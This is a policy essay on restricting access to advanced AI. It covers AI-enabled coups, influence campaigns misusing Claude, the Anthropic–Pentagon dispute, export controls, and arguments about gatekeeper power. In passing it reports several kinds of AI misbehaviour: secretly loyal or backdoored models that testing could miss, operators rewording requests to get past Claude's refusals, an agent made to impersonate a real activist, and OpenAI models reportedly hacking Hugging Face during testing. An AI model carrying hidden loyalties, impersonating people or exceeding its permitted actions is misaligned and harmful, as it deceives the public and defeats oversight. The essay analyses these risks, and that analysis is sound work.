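The better a gatekeeper keeps a capability from everyone else (premise 4), the more important it is that the gatekeeper doesn't misuse it (premise 5). This matters more for some capabilities than for others. If a company refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, its chief executive gains almost nothing that would help to rule a country, but exclusive use of the best AI for hacking, persuasion or political strategy would help a great deal. A developer can therefore restrict biological weapons knowledge tightly without much risk of creating a dictator, but it can't assume the same about every other capability that seems too dangerous to release.

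### How plausible is an AI-enabled coup?

The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. AI systems that are loyal to leaders or have secret loyalties are also most dangerous after governments and armies have handed a lot of work to AI. Armies are cautious about new weapons, and voters and legislators would have time to object. Forethought replies that war, or the fear of losing one, could make everyone less careful. This has happened with other weapons, but those cases don't show how likely it is with AI.

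The history of coups is also somewhat reassuring. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are very rare in established democracies. Davidson told AXRP that this is largely because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. If so, the record is weak evidence about an army of robots, which would have whatever loyalties its developers gave it. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed if a tenth of the forces were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during the crisis. A seemingly safe rule that military AI should stand aside when the law is unclear could therefore help the plotter.

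Competition between AI companies would make some of these routes harder. An executive who tried to build a secret army would have to hide it from rivals and governments whose AI is almost as good. Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher if one project is far ahead, though it still sees a serious risk if there are several competing projects. Competition offers less protection against an elected leader, who can regulate all the companies at once and may need only an ordinary product from one of them.

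Anthropic's Mythos model made the hacking route seem closer in 2026. Mythos can find and exploit software flaws by itself, and Anthropic initially considered it too dangerous for public release. If one model can replace a team of skilled hackers, a plot to cut off communications or payments at a critical moment needs fewer people, which leaves fewer who might reveal it. But Forethought's hacking route ends with the attacker in command of an automated army, and in 2025 Forethought judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or common enough for that. Switching off a capital's phones for a day would not by itself give an attacker control of the country, though it might help them take control if they already had some troops.

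Anthropic's limited release of Mythos had mixed effects on this risk. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so that they could repair their systems first. Those repairs make a surprise attack harder, whoever attempts it. But this also let a private company decide which organisations could prepare first.

### Is a chief executive as dangerous as a president?

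In Forethought's account, the most likely misusers are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. An AI company's chief executive has no soldiers and no legal right to govern, but controls the training of the models and so has the best opportunity to give them a secret loyalty. The executive may also be able to see the company's real capabilities before anyone outside does, and to decide how much computing power each project gets.

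A head of state has almost the opposite strengths to an AI company's chief executive. A president has legal authority, an army and a public following, but usually has to get AI from somebody else. Each therefore has some power to block the other. A government can seize a company's data centres if the chief executive seems to be planning to take power, and a company can refuse to supply a leader who wants to use AI against opponents. The worst case may be that the two cooperate, or that the government takes over AI development and one person gains both kinds of power.

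A head of state seems a more immediate danger than an AI company executive. A leader who wants to weaken the courts and harass the opposition could start with today's AI, and several governments already use it to watch their critics. An executive trying to take power would need AI that can do the work of a company's staff and perhaps of an army. But protections against executives may take years to develop, and a company's leaders have little reason to start on them early. In its safety policy, Anthropic recommends controls on chief executives for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them itself.

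### What does AI add to a political campaign?

Parties and candidates also seek power, but they usually try to win it lawfully by persuading voters. AI mostly lets them make more advertisements and posts, in more versions, for less money. The case for restricting their access is weaker because the uplift is modest and most of the uses are legitimate.

The US midterm elections of 2026 were the first in which American campaigns used AI advertisements on a large scale. Researchers at Wesleyan University had counted 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that their count had reached 220 videos by October 11, with $137 million spent on them,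 compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that spending had totaled $187 million and that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

These figures probably miss many advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff recognizing AI images, and it calls its totals an undercount. The amount spent is also a poor measure of what AI changed, because it paid mainly for showing the advertisements, and campaigns would probably have spent most of it on other advertisements without AI.

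Many of the uses were harmless. A campaign that needs a picture of two people shaking hands can generate one instead of buying stock footage. At the other extreme, Rogelberg describes an advertisement by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. It showed an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. More than 70% of the AI videos counted by October were not labeled as using AI.

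A label might not have solved the problem. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence voters even when they can see that AI made the video. Others may stop believing anything, which makes it hard to vote based on facts. Ernesto Calvo of the University of Maryland predicted in The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI videos would gradually make voters care less about accuracy. These long-term effects are plausible, but they are forecasts, and nobody has yet shown how many votes the advertisements changed.

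AI campaign ads may have lost candidates some votes. FiftyPlusOne's blog post *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that these ads can backfire because Americans do not trust AI. Andrew Cuomo drew widespread criticism for using them against Zohran Mamdani in New York's 2025 mayoral race. More than half of campaign consultants still say they use AI regularly, though much of that work is behind the scenes.

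Banning all campaign use of AI would be a clumsy way to deal with the Paxton advertisement, because it would also take away the handshake pictures, the translated leaflets and the first drafts of speeches. A narrower rule would stop a model from showing a real candidate saying something they never said. It would block most of the deception and few ordinary uses, so it would do much better on Anderljung and Hazell's test. It would also block some satire, and a campaign could still look for a video model without such a rule.

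### What happens when campaigns use fake people?

Hidden campaigns are harder to justify than misleading advertisements because voters do not know who is speaking. In Kenya, one operator chose the political message beforehand, then used Claude to write posts in batches of 50, telling it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Anthropic found that many of the posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same method to promote shops.

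The Kenyan campaign apparently failed to reach any real people, and Anthropic put it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence campaign spreads. Anthropic found it through a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed the activity returning to its own platform. The operator may well have been using more than one company's models, which is a bigger worry than the campaign's reach for anyone who relies on bans. By sharing information, the two companies did more than either could have done alone.

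A man in rural Bangladesh, working to benefit the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, automated the process further. He used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. He aimed them at supporters who could not read well and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party had paid for or directed his work, so a rule against parties misusing AI would not have covered him.

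Companies also sell this work. Anthropic traced a platform aimed at Malaysian voters to a technology firm in Istanbul. The platform combined about a thousand fake accounts with census and electoral data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and targeted divisions over race, religion and royalty. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account. The firm also generated dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician. When Claude refused to help with some of this, the operators reworded their requests and carried on.

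In the Iranian case, the operators used AI to impersonate a real activist. Anthropic linked the campaign to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and its political wing. The operators gave an AI agent about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and told it that it was now that person. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to AI. The campaign also collected profiles of people inside Iran, including their occupations and whether they had ever been arrested. The profiles could endanger them if the Iranian authorities obtained the files.

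This movement deceived the people it hoped to win over and recorded information about them that the repressive government it opposes could use. Some people will sympathise with its aims, but there is still reason to stop this conduct, just as some government surveillance is unacceptable even though the government has lawful authority.

Most of the influence campaigns that Anthropic found attracted little or no attention from real people, partly because the company stopped some of them early, so it can't show what they would have achieved. The campaigns that reached the most real people used state media, including radio and global television. AI-generated text is less useful to someone who has no audience. A ruling party that controls a national broadcaster already has one, so the same AI model may help it far more than it helps a challenger with a thousand fake accounts.

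### Who decides which political uses are misuse?

Any company that restricts political uses of AI has to decide which ones are wrong, and that decision can affect who wins power. OpenAI tries to avoid taking sides by banning campaigning altogether in its usage policy. But a ban that applies to everyone can still favor the incumbent. A president has speechwriters, press officers and constant news coverage, while a new candidate may rely on a few volunteers and a chatbot.

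A rule is easier to apply fairly when it concerns the method and not the message. The Kenyan and Malaysian operators helped people in power, and the Bangladeshi and Iranian ones helped their opponents. All four used false identities or invented news, so Anthropic could ban them without deciding who should govern those countries. A rule against "extremist" or "destabilising" content would have forced it to make that choice, and governments often apply such words to their critics.

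Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe how the methods developers use to make models safe work equally well for suppressing political views. The same technique can stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb or what happened in Tiananmen Square. A developer can remove unwanted material from the training data, train the finished model to refuse certain questions, or add hidden instructions and filters when people use it.

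Some governments already use the methods this way. According to reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Company leaders can do something similar without a government order. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of the changes led Grok to praise Hitler, so a person who can easily change a model's politics may not be able to control the result.

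Ball and Hackemann count the use of these methods as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge what is happening. The Chinese refusal lists clearly meet the first criterion for misuse. The second is useful because it also covers companies, which can do harm without breaking any law.

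The test helps less in close cases. A company that blocks fake videos of candidates limits expression, but it also protects voters from deception. Whether blocking the videos serves the powerful depends on whom they attack and who else can make them. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about the limits of free speech, and they designed the test to catch only clear cases.

Some people would respond by weakening the safeguards, arguing that jailbreaks let people in repressive countries get censored information. Ball and Hackemann take the argument seriously but still support safety training, since the same jailbreak can help a terrorist. A compromise would be to make refusals very reliable for biological weapons and leave political questions much more open. Developers could do that now, but a government that wanted more censorship could order them to restrict political answers.

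Others think the danger of censorship is exaggerated, because independent courts in democracies protect free speech and authoritarian governments can simply ban foreign models. Ball and Hackemann agree that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering AI companies to censor. But they note that the Constitution might also protect a company that slants its own model. American users would then have little legal protection against a politically biased chatbot. They could switch to another one if they noticed the bias and a better model was available.

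## Can an AI company refuse its own government?

An American company can decline to sell something to its government, but it is less clear whether the government may punish the company for declining. This question came up in 2026, when Anthropic insisted on two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a risk to national security.

### The contract and its two exclusions

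US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The order describes terms that were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Open Magazine's *The Claude War* says the second exclusion covers weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control.

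The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did not at first treat these limits as a security problem. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the two sides began discussing deploying Claude more widely on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so other suppliers faced the same demand.

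### What the emails show

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, negotiated by email from December to early March. Their emails became public at the end of June through one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Constantin (2026) concluded in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* that the two men were arguing less about access to Claude than about who decides how the military uses AI.

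Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. His objection to mass surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A better model would strengthen this objection to surveillance even as it weakened the one to autonomous weapons.

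Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. He later said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. This is the department's best concrete example, because nobody would want an officer to wait on the phone for a supplier's permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

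The department also objected to a conversation between an Anthropic executive and a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the conversation to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the conversation raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

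### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

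Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and wrote that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

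Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. He relied on a four-page memorandum in which Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said that they were "very close".

### How Anthropic both won and lost in court

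News reports of Anthropic's victories and defeats are about different cases. Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and each designation has its own legal basis, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The company challenged one designation in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that Congress gave sole power to review designations under the second law.

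Section 3252, the law in the California case, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

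The other law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict to spare one company a financial loss. On September 25 the court ruled against Anthropic 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

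The two courts also read the same history differently. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term. The department had kept giving Anthropic work throughout its years of campaigning for AI safety. Lin drew the opposite conclusion because Anthropic's limits had been in the contract for two years without causing alarm, and the penalties came the day after Amodei publicly criticised the government's position.

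The timing cannot settle the question, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement. The majority can point out that Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, and that his ultimatum was about the contract. The memorandum supports Lin, since Michael listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. His friendly email of March 4 is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

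The third judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighbouring words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion, which does not describe a contractor openly enforcing its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own wording indicates that it had different threats in mind.

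| Court | What the case is about | Latest result | Position by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal trial court, California | The section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | Anthropic won on August 27 | Lin refused to delay her injunction |
| Ninth Circuit appeals court | The government's appeal against Lin's provisional order of March | No ruling | Both sides agreed to pause it until the D.C. Circuit had ruled |
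| D.C. Circuit appeals court | The designation under the 2018 law | The government won on September 25 | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He noted that it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have supported the request.

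For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems. It cannot enforce the wider boycott Hegseth announced, and civilian agencies cannot carry out Trump's order. In practice, the surviving designation may affect more than it legally covers. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

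### What can a contract do on a classified network?

If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two exclusions, the company could not have checked whether officials respected them. Lin found that the limits in the existing contract were "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the scores do not go to Anthropic, and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot change a model or switch it off after delivering it.

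This makes the Pentagon different from the Malian consultant, whose account Anthropic could watch and close. If military analysts used Claude to build files on millions of Americans, Anthropic wouldn't find out unless somebody told it.

A contractual limit could still influence the people who have to carry out an order. A government lawyer could cite it when objecting to a programme, and an employee could report a breach. Anthropic could also refuse to supply the next model if it learned that officials had broken the terms. These protections are modest and depend on someone inside the government being willing to speak up.

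Training gives a company more control. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse to help with mass surveillance, the model would still refuse when running on the classified network. But the government says it fears this kind of control, and its lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect its own moral views, whatever the contract said.

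The same point mattered in the D.C. Circuit. Jones Walker, a law firm, noted in the spring that the court had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Lin had found that Anthropic could do nothing to a model once the government was running it. The appeals court's majority looked at the period before delivery, when Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and at the fact that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

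The majority's reading could therefore perversely discourage companies from training limits into their models, since doing so could count as manipulating the product, even though a limit that exists only on paper leaves the government able to do what it likes. Even full disclosure might not help the supplier, because the majority held that motive is irrelevant.

The government's worry is reasonable. A soldier needs to know how a model will behave, and an unexpected refusal could get people killed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, but testing can miss a backdoor or a secret loyalty. But the government lacked evidence that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to plant one. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US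 Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every large language model, so it doesn't justify the Pentagon excluding one supplier while buying from another.

### The suppliers who said yes

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to a competitor, so he was not a neutral judge. But any safeguard on a classified network has to overcome the problems Anthropic faced, namely that the supplier may be unable to see what the customer is doing or to stop it.

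Hegseth's January instruction made it harder for suppliers to insist on their own limits. If every contract must allow any lawful use, a company that keeps such limits cannot win the Pentagon's business, and each company knows that a competitor may accept the terms. Some of the competitors' employees took Anthropic's side. A group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities. In California, 38 people who work on AI at major companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating how people might misuse the technology.

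Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told Lin it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked what the designation meant for them. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. That is a fair point about Anthropic, but it would not reassure a smaller company that depended on defence work.

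The quality of Anthropic's models gave the company some bargaining power. Michael kept negotiating after the designation. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. A government with an equally good model from another supplier would have had less reason to keep talking.

### The export-control order of June 2026

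In June the government used a different power over Anthropic, this time to restrict other people's access to the company's models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* that US officials had told Anthropic to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models.

The Commerce Department acted on June 12, and the models returned on July 1. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*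 (October 2026) and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The executive order does not require companies to get a licence, which is permission they must have before they act, and a 19-day withdrawal and one request to OpenAI are a small sample. But any developer that saw Anthropic lose its two best models overnight has a strong reason to treat the government's next request as an instruction. If the government can stop a release and companies wait for its approval, their compliance is barely voluntary.

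An informal system also lacks some protections that a formal one has. A licensing law would normally set out who decides, by what criteria and how quickly, and a company could challenge a refusal in court. Now, developers and the public may not know why the government objected to a model. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Several bills in Congress would give the government legal power to block dangerous models, which would at least make the rules public.

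There may be good reasons to keep the most capable hacking models from foreign users, and the argument for access restrictions often calls for such an order. But within four months, the same government demanded unrestricted use of an AI company's models for itself and restricted their use by others. Someone who trusts the government will see these as two parts of a sensible security policy, but anyone worried about what the gatekeeper itself might do (premise 5) will be less comfortable with the combination.

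### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow?

The best argument for the Pentagon is about accountability, and it does not depend on whether Hegseth behaved well. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but the public does not elect Anthropic's chief executive. If suppliers could decide which lawful military operations to support, a few companies would have power over foreign policy without having to answer for it.

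People who like Anthropic's two exclusions would like some other exclusions less. A future supplier might forbid the military to use its model to defend a particular ally, or forbid an agency to use it to enforce a tax law that the supplier's owner dislikes. Most people would want the government to prevail in those cases.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so he was not claiming a right to stop the military from doing anything. That is a good answer as long as the government has another supplier to turn to. It becomes weaker if one company's model is far ahead of the rest. Such a lead protects the company from pressure, but it also means that refusing to supply the model may decide whether an operation can happen at all.

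Anthropic's case rests on the claim that "lawful" is a weak limit on how a government uses AI. Forethought warned that AI lets a government use its existing powers much more fully. An officer may be free to read one person's public posts, but legislators had little need to forbid reading everyone's because until recently nobody could. The executive branch also makes the first judgment about what the law allows it to do, often in secret, and a court may not hear about a surveillance programme for years.

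Congress should replace outdated laws with better ones. A supplier's contract is a poor substitute, since it covers one company's product until the next negotiation and the public has no say in it. But Congress can take years to act, and manufacturers often know more than their customers about when a product will fail. A supplier that thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose, or that the law has a gap, should not have to take part while it waits for Congress.

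These positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. The government can decide what the law allows, and a company can decide what it wants to sell. Lin accepted both when she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. If a company loses only the contract by refusing, it can weigh its principles against the money. But if the government can also label it a security threat and frighten off its other customers, few companies will be able to refuse.

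The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that outcome more likely. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority has given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority would answer that the department cannot fight a war with software whose maker may refuse to cooperate. That may justify changing suppliers, but it does not explain why the department needed to use a law about sabotage to do so.

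Anthropic's refusal succeeded in the narrow sense that the company never accepted the clause. It is doubtful how much this protected anybody, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers for the uses Anthropic had excluded. The courts have so far saved Anthropic from the worst penalties, but they took months and disagreed with each other.

The government's restraint also mattered. In April, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted that the administration was reportedly letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude, although one designation was still in force. And when Anthropic missed the deadline in February, Hegseth, who had other suppliers, excluded the company rather than use the Defense Production Act to compel it. A government that badly needed a model with no close rival would have much more reason to compel its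 maker, which would have little besides the courts to rely on.

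## Does restricting access give too much power to those who keep it?

Restricting access to AI always leaves somebody with the capability, and some critics think this concentration of power is more dangerous than the misuse that restrictions prevent.

### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made the argument at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them.

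Howard thinks nobody can make a general-purpose AI model that works only for good purposes, just as nobody can make such a computer or pen. A regulator who wants to guarantee safety therefore has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service, such as a filtered chatbot. The company's staff still have the full model, and their lead grows because they can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better one.

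Other people would then try to get the full model. Some would steal the weights, or bribe or blackmail an employee. Rich companies and governments would train their own models, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million each. Others would seek powerful jobs at the companies that hold the models, or in the government departments that regulate them. A gatekeeper's good intentions today are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave later, because the people who most wanted the power may be running it by then.

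Enforcement could also require a lot of surveillance. Howard pointed out that the world had more computing capacity in gaming machines than in AI, and that people can link their computers over the internet to train a model. He quoted Yonadav Shavit, an AI policy researcher who studied how governments could monitor AI chips. Shavit accepted that complete enforcement would mean policing how citizens use their personal computers, which he considered highly unacceptable.

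Howard's argument gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful. If progress stalls, he expects licensing to be unnecessary and to favour large companies somewhat, which society could tolerate. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, whoever has sole use of it gains an enormous advantage. Supporters of restriction therefore can't answer him just by saying that AI is too dangerous to share.

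Howard's claim that nobody can stop model weights from spreading is hard to reconcile with his claim that restriction would leave them in very few hands. He could reply that the weights would spread mainly to people who can pay or are willing to steal, while everyone else would have only the filtered chatbot. But that requires the thieves to keep the weights to themselves, because a single public leak would make them available to everyone.

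Events have also weakened parts of the essay. Howard argued that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, but OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. He also thought society had time to learn before it regulated, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. Less than three years later, Anthropic was holding Mythos back from the public. His worry about unequal access is still valid, and faster progress makes it more urgent.

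Howard would rather regulate how people use AI. He would hold users liable for harm, make them disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure the infrastructure itself. If benchtop DNA printers could make a dangerous pathogen, for example, governments should secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but it would be much smaller than restricting the world's computers.

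### Stimson's case for resilience

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes a more practical case in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), based on what happened after Anthropic limited access to Mythos. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and therefore expects an open model with the same risky abilities as Mythos within about a year. Closed foreign models outside American control may catch up too.

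Stimson thinks governments should spend that time making computer systems harder to attack. A government that delays attackers but does not repair its systems will be just as vulnerable when the delay ends. But the people who have to fix the software flaws that Mythos finds often can't keep up with the reports they already have, and the Trump administration proposed cutting the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by $700 million.

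Stimson also describes a small abuse of a gatekeeper's power. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its filters passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users about the switch except when the filters suspected distillation. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible on June 11. The episode shows that a company can give some users worse answers without telling them.

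The government's export-control order came the next day, after Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable. Stimson worries that a government could use safety measures like this to punish companies it dislikes, especially since the Pentagon had recently been fighting Anthropic. Foreign governments have also noticed that they depend on American models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, mentions a Financial Times report that Britain was assessing what it would lose without access to the best ones.

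But Stimson accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and objects mainly to relying on restriction for years. Restriction and repair can also support each other, as they did when Project Glasswing gave companies time for repairs. It is not clear that restriction diverts money from repairs, since refusing a customer costs the public very little, but it may divert political attention if officials think they have already dealt with the danger.

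### Can everyone check everyone else?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a broader case for wide access in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person might win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks AI for cybersecurity would work the same way, because people would use it to repair every system. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has argued similarly that the most advanced AI is "too powerful to centralize".

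The comparison works for lawyers because each side can answer the other, but it works less well for offence-dominant capabilities. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei gave biology as a likely example. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

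Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical weapons partly as an exception. He wants companies to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute takes this as a sign that Zuckerberg's approach isn't reliable for other threats, such as hacking. That doesn't follow, because software companies can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, faster than anyone can vaccinate millions of people. It is harder to answer Wroe's other objection, that even if wide access eventually makes everyone safer, attackers might do enormous damage before defenders catch up.

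Zuckerberg's own plan also gives the government a head start. He proposes that companies share partly trained models with it, so that it can fix critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He accepts that the government might have "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but one of the institutions whose power he wants citizens to balance would have the best AI first.

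### Does it help if voters choose the gatekeeper?

Wroe thinks critics of restriction offer a false choice between giving advanced AI to everyone and giving it to an authoritarian state. He wants accountable, elected governments to regulate it instead. Amodei made a similar argument on X in August 2026, comparing regulators to courts. He wrote that courts can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He added that rules can favour small companies. California's AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

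The comparison with courts is a good argument that restrictions need not be authoritarian. A judge has to apply published rules and give reasons, and a higher court can overrule the decision. An AI regulator with the same limits would have much less room to abuse its power than a minister who can block a model for any reason.

Real restrictions often lack those limits. An elected government imposed the June export controls, but voters could not easily judge them without knowing the government's reasons. Elections also give an unpopular minority little protection, since most voters may not object when the government surveils it. And the home government is one of the possible misusers. Wroe's argument therefore supports only those restrictions by elected governments that the public and the courts can check.

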